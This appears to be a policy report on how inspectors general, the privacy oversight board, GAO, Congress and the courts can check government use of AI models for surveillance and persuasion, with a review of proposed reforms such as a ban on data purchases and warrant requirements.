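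Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. Their agencies had cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had obviously broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work wasn't irreparable harm, because the president could give proper notice and lawfully remove them a month later. She did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) shows.

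By then the president had nominated replacements for four of the eight. One was Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman nominated for the Labor Department. Reyes paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court ruling on removal power, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for a final judgment. The former inspectors general might still win another remedy, such as back pay.

A district court found the dismissals of inspectors general unlawful. Greenblatt (2025), a former head of the inspectors general's council, wrote in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* that this confirmed what many had long maintained. But the ruling is little reassurance to an inspector general deciding whether to investigate a programme the White House cares about, because a president can ignore the notice rule, face a lawsuit and some criticism, and still get the vacancy he wanted.

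### The case for presidential control

The administration argues that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive branch's power, so he must be able to remove the people who use it. On this view, an official whom the president can't dismiss is accountable to nobody, because voters can remove a president but not an auditor.

The Supreme Court largely adopted this reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It voted six to three to strike down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such protections since 1935. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

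*Slaughter* doesn't decide what happens to inspectors general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for instance by making rules for them or suing them. Inspectors general mostly examine the government itself. The notice rule also limits the president much less than the trade commission's law did, because it delays a dismissal without restricting the reasons for it. Those differences give the notice rule a reasonable chance of surviving.

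The government could reply that an inspector general who subpoenas a company or investigates a contractor for fraud acts against private parties, and that even a 30-day delay keeps someone in office against the president's will. *Slaughter* left open whether the president can directly remove lower officials whom an agency's head appoints, including the inspectors general at smaller agencies.

The accountability argument for letting a president dismiss officials is fairly convincing for regulators, who make rules that people have to obey. It is weaker for officials who can only read files and write reports. Voters can't hold a president responsible for secret surveillance unless they hear about it, and they may not hear about it if he can dismiss whoever finds it.

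### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes across the government. By law it has five members, no more than three of them from one party. It has reviewed Section 702, Executive Order 12333 and the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025). In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the phone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board had no power to stop the programme, but it published a detailed account that lawmakers could use, and Congress ended the programme the following year.

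On 21 January 2025 the White House told two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or be removed. Neither resigned, and the president removed them. The chair was already leaving, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. Without three members, the board can't open or close projects, though its staff may continue those it had already approved, according to The Record.

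LeBlanc and Felten sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. The law doesn't expressly protect members from dismissal, but Walton inferred protection from the board's independence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. An appeals court suspended his order that July, drawing on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power harms the government more than staying out harms the official (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

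The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board. Four days later, a federal appeals panel considered the president's removal of members of two boards in light of *Slaughter* (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

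Winning the appeal might not restore the board's quorum. Felten's term had already expired, and he could have stayed on only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he returned and nobody else joined, the board would have two members, too few for a quorum.

The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to restrain powerful agencies after *Slaughter*. But quorum rules for a watchdog weaken oversight, because a president who wants less scrutiny can remove members until too few remain for a quorum and the board can't act.

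Williams, the last remaining member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, maintains that the board is "open for business" and points out that it has lacked a quorum several times before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. In April 2026 the board issued a staff report supporting Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden complained that Williams, who had served in Trump's first Justice Department, was calling for more warrantless spying. A spokesperson replied that the report followed rules the full board had adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

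The staff may have done careful work, but the board was more persuasive when members of both parties had to argue over a report and could publish dissents. Its authority is also limited to counterterrorism, so it could examine a list of protesters that the FBI made while investigating political violence as terrorism, but perhaps not one that ICE made to protect its officers from assault.

### Civil liberties offices and the intelligence director

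Federal law requires agencies such as the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security to have an officer for privacy and civil liberties. These officers advise on new programmes, handle complaints and report regularly to Congress. They can object before an agency uses a model on any data, whereas an inspector general usually investigates afterwards. But they work for the official whose plans they are questioning.

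In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security moved to eliminate nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, arguing that the office obstructed immigration enforcement. Advocacy groups sued, and the department said it would continue the work the law requires. Congress can require a department to keep such an office, but the office still depends on the department for staff. Congress will find it harder to make the department staff the office well enough to review a complicated AI contract.

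The intelligence director's office, ODNI, has a civil liberties officer and an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies. Bill Pulte, the housing official whose selection had derailed the renewal of Section 702, was due to become acting director on 19 June 2026, according to *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He served only briefly, and by 29 July the Senate had confirmed Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the permanent director.

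DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* that ODNI had gone through repeated staff cuts under Pulte before Clayton took over. It is unclear how many of the cuts affected people who check the agencies' work. ODNI's framework for purchased data relies on such people because it leaves most decisions to the agencies.

### GAO and the intelligence committees

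GAO is the watchdog best protected from the president. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on limited grounds. This arrangement also limits GAO's powers, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO can therefore say that an agency spent money illegally on a chatbot, but Congress can't simply give GAO the power to punish the agency. The last comptroller general's term ended in December 2025, and an acting head took over.

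Agencies must give GAO the records it needs, and GAO can sue if they refuse. But it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002, a judge dismissed its lawsuit against Vice President Cheney over the records of an energy task force. Refusals are still a problem outside intelligence too. Government Executive reported in August 2026 that agencies had refused to give a watchdog information about the size of DOGE.

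The same month, the Senate confirmed a group of oversight and workforce officials. According to Newhouse (2026), *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*, several were to lead agencies the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

The House and Senate intelligence committees can learn things that GAO can't. The law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. They can issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and influence the agencies' budgets. However, the majority party controls subpoenas, and it is often the president's own party. A member in the minority who learns about an alarming classified programme can question officials and alert colleagues, but normally can't tell the public what it does.

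The dispute over Section 702 shows the committees' leverage and its limits. Senators let the law lapse in June 2026 over concerns about Pulte. At the time of Clayton's July hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) suggested that replacing Pulte could clear the way for renewal.

Pulte left the post within seven weeks of the lapse, but Congress had still not renewed the law by late November. Renewal was the strongest thing lawmakers could withhold, yet withholding it changed very little for the people whose messages were in the database, because surveillance continued under existing orders.

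### How an insider can report a classified programme

A civil servant who sees an agency misuse a model on an unclassified system can usually tell an inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, and sometimes the press. The Office of Special Counsel, which also enforces the Hatch Act, has a separate unit for such disclosures. If the agency retaliates, most can eventually take their case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can now remove its members at will. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a dismissed board member's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

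Someone in an intelligence agency has a narrower route, because giving classified information to a reporter can be a crime. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" normally starts with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee must notify the agency's head and follow directions on secure contact before approaching the committees directly.

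This procedure nearly failed in 2019. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The committees got the complaint only because the inspector general had told them it existed. Trump dismissed him the following April, in one of the two removals that led to the 2022 notice rule.

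The definition of an urgent concern could also exclude the first test case, because it covers serious abuses and violations of law but not differences of opinion about public policy. If the agency's lawyers had approved the list of likely protesters, they could call an analyst's objection a policy disagreement. The law does cover contractors' staff, so an AI company's engineer with a security clearance could report what a customer was doing with the model.

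### What audits have found so far

No inspector general appears to have published an audit of a language model that an agency used to monitor Americans. The nearest precedents concern simpler tools and suggest that agencies often don't know what their own staff are doing.

In 2021 GAO examined federal law enforcement's use of facial recognition. Fourteen agencies had used systems belonging to others, such as state police or private companies, but only one tracked which ones its employees used. Another agency told GAO its staff used no such systems, then polled them and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches. Six agencies had used facial recognition on images from the unrest and protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020. They told GAO they were looking for people suspected of crimes.

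Shared accounts caused a similar problem in the Homeland Security inspector general's audit of phone-location data. In January 2025 the same office reported that the department had taken steps to govern its use of AI but needed to do more to ensure that use was appropriate. An employee who can open a chatbot in any browser is harder to track than one who must log in to a facial recognition system.

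### What an AI inquiry would need

To investigate the list of protesters, an inspector general would have to reconstruct what officials asked for and what the model did.

| Evidence | What it could show | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether officials asked for protesters or for people planning violence | The agency treated them as short-lived records and deleted them |
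| Outputs, including discarded ones | Whom the model flagged and whom it ruled out | The system saved only the final list |
| Search logs | Which databases an AI agent opened, and for whom | Several employees shared an account |
| Model version and settings | Whether investigators can repeat the analysis | The supplier has replaced the model |
| Brokers' and AI companies' records | What data the agency bought, and whether safety filters raised an alarm | The supplier can't see how the agency uses its model |

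The official's prompt is probably the most valuable evidence, since so many of the rules depend on the official's purpose. Asking a model why it flagged someone is a poor substitute, because models can give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. Running the same prompt again may also produce a different list of people, even with the same version of the model.

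No general law requires agencies to keep every prompt. The Federal Records Act requires them to preserve records of their decisions and activities, but they may delete many routine records once staff no longer need them, and a chat with a model could easily look routine. A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers White House records, and the administration is trying to overturn it in court. In October 2026, appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer on what limits would remain on a president's control of his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. If the administration wins, prompts that White House aides wrote might no longer exist when a later inquiry needs them.

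Cost is a weak excuse for deleting logs. The year of messages from a million people in the earlier calculation is about 1.1 terabytes of text. Storing it would cost around $22 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte, although secure government systems cost more.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep a complete log of what the model read, because the log would be a second copy of a million people's messages, which another official could misuse. The intelligence agencies' minimisation rules would also require them to delete much of it. An agency could reduce this conflict by logging the prompt, the answer and a reference number for each document instead of the document itself. Investigators could then see how the search worked, but they couldn't check whether the model had read the messages correctly once the agency had deleted them.

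Whether anyone outside an agency has records of its AI use depends on where the model runs. OpenAI operates its Pentagon models in the cloud with its own filters, so it may hold records that an inspector general could subpoena. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. That arrangement best protects military secrets from a supplier, but it leaves the agency with the only copy of the evidence, so a subpoena to Anthropic would have produced very little.

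An inspector general's office also needs people who can understand the logs. Many of its staff are auditors, lawyers and criminal investigators, and AI companies can pay engineers far more than the office can. A human analyst would need about 14 years to read model-written summaries of a million people, at 500 tokens each. A model could read them for about $2,500, at the prices assumed earlier, and pick out those that mention protests or politics. But if the watchdog used the same model as the agency, it might miss that model's errors, so investigators would still have to check a random sample by hand.

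## Can citizens challenge AI surveillance or propaganda in court?

A court, unlike the watchdogs, can order an agency to stop using a model. But a citizen who sues over secret surveillance usually loses before any judge decides whether it was legal, because she can't prove that it affected her. Plaintiffs have done better when challenging government actions they could see, such as prosecutions, deportations and public threats.

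### Proving an injury

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Army's domestic spying in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). Activists argued that the Army's files on lawful protests discouraged people from speaking freely. They lost, five to four, because they had not shown "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". Army agents had taken much of the information from newspapers and public meetings, and the activists couldn't point to anything the Army had done to them with it. An agency sued for making a list of likely protesters from public posts would probably cite this case first.

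*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made secret surveillance even harder to challenge. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued over Section 702 because they often spoke to foreigners who were likely targets. The Court, again divided five to four, required an injury that was "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be injured, the government would have had to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the FISA Court's approval, intercept the contact's communications and pick up a conversation with a plaintiff. The Court regarded this as speculation. It also refused to count as an injury the money some plaintiffs had spent flying abroad to talk to their contacts in person.

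A few months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked an order that made Verizon give the NSA its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the NSA had its records. In 2015 an appeals court let it sue and held that the collection of these records went beyond what Congress had authorised.

A leak about purchased data might help a plaintiff less. If a leaked contract showed that an agency had bought the locations of nearly every phone in Ohio, an Ohioan could show that the agency has her data, but not that a model examined it or put her on a list.

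Even people who can prove they are on the list might not be able to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false label, because the other 6,332 people's labels had stayed in the company's files. An AI model's false prediction that someone will join a protest could also stay in a file for years, and that person might be unable to sue for the same reason.

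Loss of privacy can count as an injury in itself. In the case over DOGE's access to federal personnel records, the judge compared the alleged harm to intrusion upon seclusion, an old legal claim against people who pry into others' private affairs. The records included Social Security numbers and health histories, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The comparison would also fit phone locations, but it would fit public posts less well.

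In *Laird*, the Court reasoned that permanent supervision of the executive branch is a job for Congress, not judges. Without a limit like this, anyone who disliked a policy could take it to court. But Congress can't supervise a programme it doesn't know about, and the people best placed to complain don't know about it either.

### State secrets

A citizen who can prove that an agency watched her may still lose if the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judges normally exclude the secret evidence and let the case continue, but they dismiss the case if it can't proceed without that evidence.

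The state secrets privilege may protect analysis more than collection. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. National Security Agency*, Taylor (2006) let a challenge to warrantless wiretapping proceed because officials had publicly admitted to the wiretaps. But the judge dismissed the claims about data mining, the computer analysis of large sets of records, because of the privilege. An appeals court threw out the rest of the case in 2007 for lack of standing. A challenge to an NSA language model would probably run into the privilege too, because the government might confirm that it holds the data but keep secret what the model does with it.

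AT&T customers spent almost 14 years on *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, a suit over the copying of internet traffic. An appeals court revived it in 2011 but warned that "procedural, evidentiary, and substantive barriers" might still defeat it (quoted in U.S. District Court, 2019). In 2015 the trial judge rejected one claim partly because the plaintiffs had misunderstood how the collection worked, but he couldn't publicly explain their mistake. He dismissed the remaining claims in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

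In a similar case, a judge dismissed a suit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, because it had not plausibly alleged that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to PEN America's *Court Dismisses PEN Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance*. An appeals court revived the case and later agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial, but ended the case because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets.

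FISA lets a judge examine surveillance evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that this procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege. The privilege should matter less for civilian agencies such as ICE, which would struggle to persuade a judge that a list of schoolteachers is a military secret.

### Suing for money

A civil rights statute from 1871 lets people sue state police officers for violating the Constitution, but no equivalent statute covers federal officers. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal agents who had searched his home without a warrant. The Court has not allowed such a claim in a new kind of case since 1980, because it says Congress should decide when federal officers pay damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it ruled out *Bivens* claims for retaliation against speech, the claim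 a protester would most want to bring.

FISA provides for damages, but they can be hard to collect. The government accidentally sent lawyers for an Islamic charity in Oregon a classified document suggesting that the NSA had tapped their calls. The courts barred the charity from using the document, so it built its case from public evidence and won damages for two of the lawyers in 2010. An appeals court reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had not permitted that kind of claim against the United States itself.

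The Privacy Act allows damages, with a minimum of $1,000, but only for intentional or wilful violations that cause actual loss. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued for emotional distress after the Social Security Administration shared records that revealed his HIV status, and the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" means financial loss. Someone who loses a job because of an agency's list might therefore recover damages, but someone who is only frightened by it would not.

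The propaganda rider and the Hatch Act give citizens no right to sue, and taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends their money.

### Keeping evidence out of a trial

Criminal defendants are in a better position because they can ask a judge to exclude evidence that the government obtained illegally. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's phone-location cases, both began with such requests. But excluding evidence helps only people who are prosecuted, and most people on a list of protesters will never be charged.

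To challenge surveillance, defendants also need to know how investigators found them. FISA requires prosecutors to notify defendants when they use evidence derived from surveillance under the act. In *Clapper*, the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court that defendants would get this notice, but the Justice Department was not giving it to people caught through Section 702. The department started doing so in October 2013, after the Court had ruled. No general federal law requires prosecutors to disclose that an AI model picked a suspect out of purchased data.

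A defendant who does learn about illegal surveillance can still lose. One judge held that searching Section 702 data for an American presumptively requires a warrant, but refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

### Suing over agency procedure

Plaintiffs have won most of their victories against government data pooling by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, including the ruling against DOGE's access to personnel records. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports another, in which a judge struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting states' unredacted voter files to compare them with immigration databases. The judge found that the voting laws the department cited exist to protect the right to vote.

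These suits work well against government AI because a plaintiff can challenge the decision to build or share a database without explaining how a model works. But they are slow, and a plaintiff who wants the sharing stopped in the meantime must prove irreparable harm. A New York judge refused to block the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies because the plaintiffs had not proved such harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The government can also argue that the case is moot because it has fixed the problem. In the personnel records case, the judge thought new procedures were unlikely to end the suit, according to Purifoy's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

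### Retaliation and coercion

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech, or to coerce a private company into doing it for them. Anthropic won its California case partly on a claim of retaliation. In the leading case on coercion, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it, offering to overlook their unrelated violations if they did. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. The next year an appeals court held that the regulator was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

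The plaintiffs lost in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided weeks after *Vullo*. Two states and five social media users had sued, alleging that federal officials pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing because they couldn't link a particular removal to a particular official's request, and the platforms had often acted on their own rules. In *Vullo*, by contrast, the NRA could identify a specific regulator, insurer and threat. If an agency used a model to flag a million posts and sent them to a platform, few users could trace what happened to theirs.

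Officials' own statements sometimes provide evidence linking the government to a platform's removal of content. In 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that the government had probably coerced Apple and Facebook into removing an app and a group that people used to report ICE activity, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had announced that Facebook removed the group after the Justice Department contacted the company.

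### The suits over non-citizens' speech

The fullest public account of how the current government has investigated protesters comes from the trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, in which university professors' groups challenged the arrest and deportation of foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises the findings. A "Tiger Team" at ICE's investigative branch reviewed about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hating the United States, Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. A senior official understood that the reports should cover only people engaged in protests because there were too many names. His office normally wrote a report on everybody it reviewed, and a language model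 could have let it do so here by drafting all 5,000.

In September 2025 Judge William Young held that officials had pursued a policy of deporting people for their views to discourage such speech. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. He also gave the plaintiff groups' members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part of his order.

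*Stanford Daily* reached a similar result in August 2026. A student newspaper and an anonymous student challenged two immigration provisions that officials had used to revoke visas and deport people. Judge Noël Wise held that both were unconstitutional when used against protected speech. The government's lawyers had accepted the findings of fact from the professors' trial. Officials had publicly said the policy was about who may be a "guest" in the country, not free speech.

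*UAW v. State Department*, which three unions filed in October 2025, is the closest suit to a first test case. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search non-citizens' posts for views it dislikes. The unions said their members faced threats and discrimination because of their views, and other members lost the chance to hear from colleagues who had stopped speaking out. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had standing and refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He has not decided whether the programme exists as the unions describe it or whether it is legal.

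The unions had pointed him to *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2026. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the Court held that a subpoena for a nonprofit's donor records injured the group as soon as it was issued, because it would deter people from associating with it. The ruling makes *Laird* a little easier to overcome, but the nonprofit knew about the subpoena because it had received it, whereas nobody is notified when an agency buys data.

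| Suit | What it challenges | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| *AAUP v. Rubio* | Deporting pro-Palestinian students and academics | The groups won at trial; the appeal awaits argument |
| *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* | Two immigration provisions used against speech | The newspaper won in August 2026 |
| *UAW v. State Department* | AI monitoring of non-citizens' posts | The judge refused to dismiss it in October 2026 |
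| *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* | Immigration penalties for people who study social media platforms | The judge blocked the policy in July 2026 while the case continues |

These plaintiffs got further than the activists in *Laird* largely because officials had arrested people and boasted about it. The publicity that frightened students also helped prove the threat in court. A government that built the same system and kept quiet about it would be much harder to sue.

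Citizens would have a simpler claim in some ways, because they wouldn't face the question disputed in the professors' appeal of whether immigration law takes such cases away from the ordinary courts. But citizens can't be deported, so an agency has fewer severe penalties to threaten them with, and fewer of them will have an obvious injury.

Winning in court may also not protect everyone. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited orders that protect people who aren't part of a lawsuit. If an order protects only a group's members, the government needs to know who they are, even when they sued because it was making lists of them. ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* objects that the groups would have to hand over their membership lists.

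### The protest list in court

Suppose a teacher suspects that ICE has put her on the list from the first test case. ICE can refuse to show her its file on her, and an intelligence agency can refuse even to confirm or deny that it has one. If she sues on suspicion alone, a judge will probably dismiss the case under *Clapper*.

If someone leaks the list and her name is on it, she can prove that the agency studied her. She might still lose under *Laird* if nothing has happened to her since. Her best reply is that buying the phone locations was a search. If a court accepts that, the search is itself an injury, and she doesn't need to show further harm.

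She could also ask the court to order the record destroyed. Eric Garris, who ran the website Antiwar.com, learned of an FBI memo about him when the Bureau released it in response to someone else's request. Having the memo allowed him to challenge it under the Privacy Act, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the FBI had to expunge it.

Her case becomes much stronger if agents question her at her school or stop her at an airport because of the list. She would then have a claim of retaliation, and ICE might have to hand over its prompts and logs before trial. ICE would say that it had another reason, so the case depends on whether she can prove that the list was the reason. If she can, the case probably goes to trial, though she is more likely to win an order against ICE than money.

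### The chatbot in court

A citizen who objects to the chatbot in the second test case has less chance. She can use the conversation to prove that it contacted her, but listening to an argument isn't normally a legal injury. If the agency hid that it ran the chatbot, she could argue that it deceived her. Courts sometimes let people sue when an agency withholds information that a statute entitles them to, but the propaganda rider doesn't entitle individuals to disclosure.

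A candidate who opposes the policy might have standing. In January 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* that candidates may challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections. Losing votes to an illegal government campaign seems at least as direct an injury, although *Bost* didn't concern persuasion. The candidate could try to sue over the breach of the rider under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act generally requires a final decision with legal consequences, and the agency would argue that a chatbot's messages aren't one. A judge would probably agree. A First Amendment claim would fail because the government may argue for its own policies.

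The outcome depends on whether the agency punished or threatened anyone over the conversation with the chatbot. Suppose a farmer tells the chatbot that he opposes the tariff, and the Department of Agriculture then cancels his loan. His retaliation claim should survive a motion to dismiss because he lost money for his opinion. If the agency only persuaded people, a court will almost certainly dismiss the case, even if the campaign was illegal and changed the result of the election.

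## Which reforms would close the gaps?

Judges can enforce only the limits already in the law, so closing most of the gaps would take new legislation. Current proposals would change what data government agencies may buy, how they may search it, what they may infer from it, how they may try to persuade citizens, or which orders an AI model should obey.

### Buying personal data

The broadest bill in Congress is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 12 March with Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Warren Davidson and Zoe Lofgren, also from opposite parties, introduced the House version, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*. The bill includes a new version of the Fourth Amendment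 Is Not For Sale Act, which stalled in the Senate in 2024.

The bill would stop federal law enforcement agencies from paying companies for personal data about US persons or people in the United States. The ban would cover access and licence fees, including subscriptions to phone-tracking tools. Personal data includes anything reasonably linkable to a person's device, which would end ICE's argument that an advertising identifier differs from a name. An agency also couldn't take the data from another agency that had bought it.

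Agencies could still pay for information that people had voluntarily made public, if the seller swore under penalty of perjury that it was public. This exception doesn't cover location data or biometric data such as face templates, so the bill would probably also end ICE's use of Clearview AI.

In the first test case, the agency would lose the phone locations but could still make its list from public posts. It could copy the posts from the internet for free, and buying them would often fall under the exception.

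The bill's purchase ban applies to law enforcement agencies, and a separate section restricts the intelligence agencies. A department that does neither kind of work, such as Education, appears to fall outside both. State and local police would only have to publish yearly figures on what they buy. Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, urges Georgia's senators to back the bill and warns of cameras that identify faces at a demonstration and plate readers that record who attended a rally. The purchase ban would cover such data if an agency bought it from a company, but not if the police collected it with their own cameras.

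The Biden White House opposed the 2024 version because it would have barred American agencies from buying data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That disadvantage is real, but a foreign government that buys an American's location data can't arrest her for attending a march. The disadvantage is also mainly a reason to restrict what brokers sell to anyone, which this bill doesn't do.

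### Searching data the government already holds

The same bill would renew Section 702, which lapsed in June, until April 2030, but would require officials to get a warrant or a FISA order before reading an American's messages in the Section 702 database. The requirement would not apply if there were an imminent threat of death or serious injury, if the person consented, or if the search were for defence against cyberattacks.

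The bill seems to have been written with AI in mind. Its definition of a query includes searches by "automated means" and searches of a subset of the data, which would settle the dispute over filter tools. The warrant rule would apply even to a search that named no one, if a significant purpose was to retrieve information about Americans. An analyst who asked a model which Americans were organising a protest would therefore need a warrant before reading the messages it found.

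The ban's effect is less clear if the model reads the messages and gives the analyst only a list of names, because the ban applies when an "officer or employee" accesses the contents. A court might treat the model's reading as the analyst's own, since another clause attributes automated searches to the employee who caused them, but that clause concerns record-keeping. The definition of a query also still requires the use of terms to retrieve information, so it may not cover a model trained on the messages.

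Other sections fill gaps outside Section 702. One would require a court order to target an American anywhere in the world, replacing the protections for Americans abroad that Congress let lapse in June. Another would normally require the FISA Court to hear from an independent technical expert when the government asks to use a new technology. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, from the Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, adds that federal law enforcement would need a warrant for people's chatbot records.

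Opponents say a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators in 2023 that the rule would amount to a ban, because agents often search before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) replies that agents could probably show probable cause whenever they had good reason to think an American was involved in a threat.

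Wray is right that many early searches would fail the test, and some might have found something important. But a warrant rule is meant to stop officials from reading people's messages to find out whether there is reason to suspect them. The privacy board reported in 2023 that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The consent and cybersecurity exceptions would also cover many searches meant to help hacking victims.

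The House rejected this approach in April, when it voted 235–191 for a renewal without a warrant rule, Nextgov reported. According to congress.wiki (2026), that bill would instead have required an attorney's approval for the FBI's searches for US persons, where a supervisor's had been enough. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing floor votes on reform, including two rival bills, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act.

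Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, which may have changed the odds of reform. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that if renewal of Section 702 waits until next year, "it's going to be a very different 702", Baratta reported. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

### Regulating analysis itself

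Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has already treated analysis of police data as an intrusion in its own right. Police in Hesse used Palantir software to search across their databases under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar one. On 16 February 2023 the court held both states' laws unconstitutional. It reasoned that combining data the police already held could reveal new things about people, including people not suspected of a crime, and therefore needed its own justification.

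The strength of that justification must depend on the data and the method. A simple comparison of a few records needs little justification, while an open-ended search for patterns across large databases, especially with self-learning software, requires evidence of a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty.

This sliding scale largely answers Wittes's worry that a rule on analysis would forbid useful work such as disease studies, because a study that singles nobody out would need little justification. It would also handle the first test case well. An agency couldn't rank everyone who might attend a march just because protests sometimes turn violent, but it could search for people connected with a plan to burn down a building if it had evidence of that plan.

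Hesse had defended its law as a way to find links between suspects quickly, and with a stricter threshold police will sometimes miss a plot that a broad search would have found. The ruling also left the details to legislators, and Hesse kept the software after rewriting its law.
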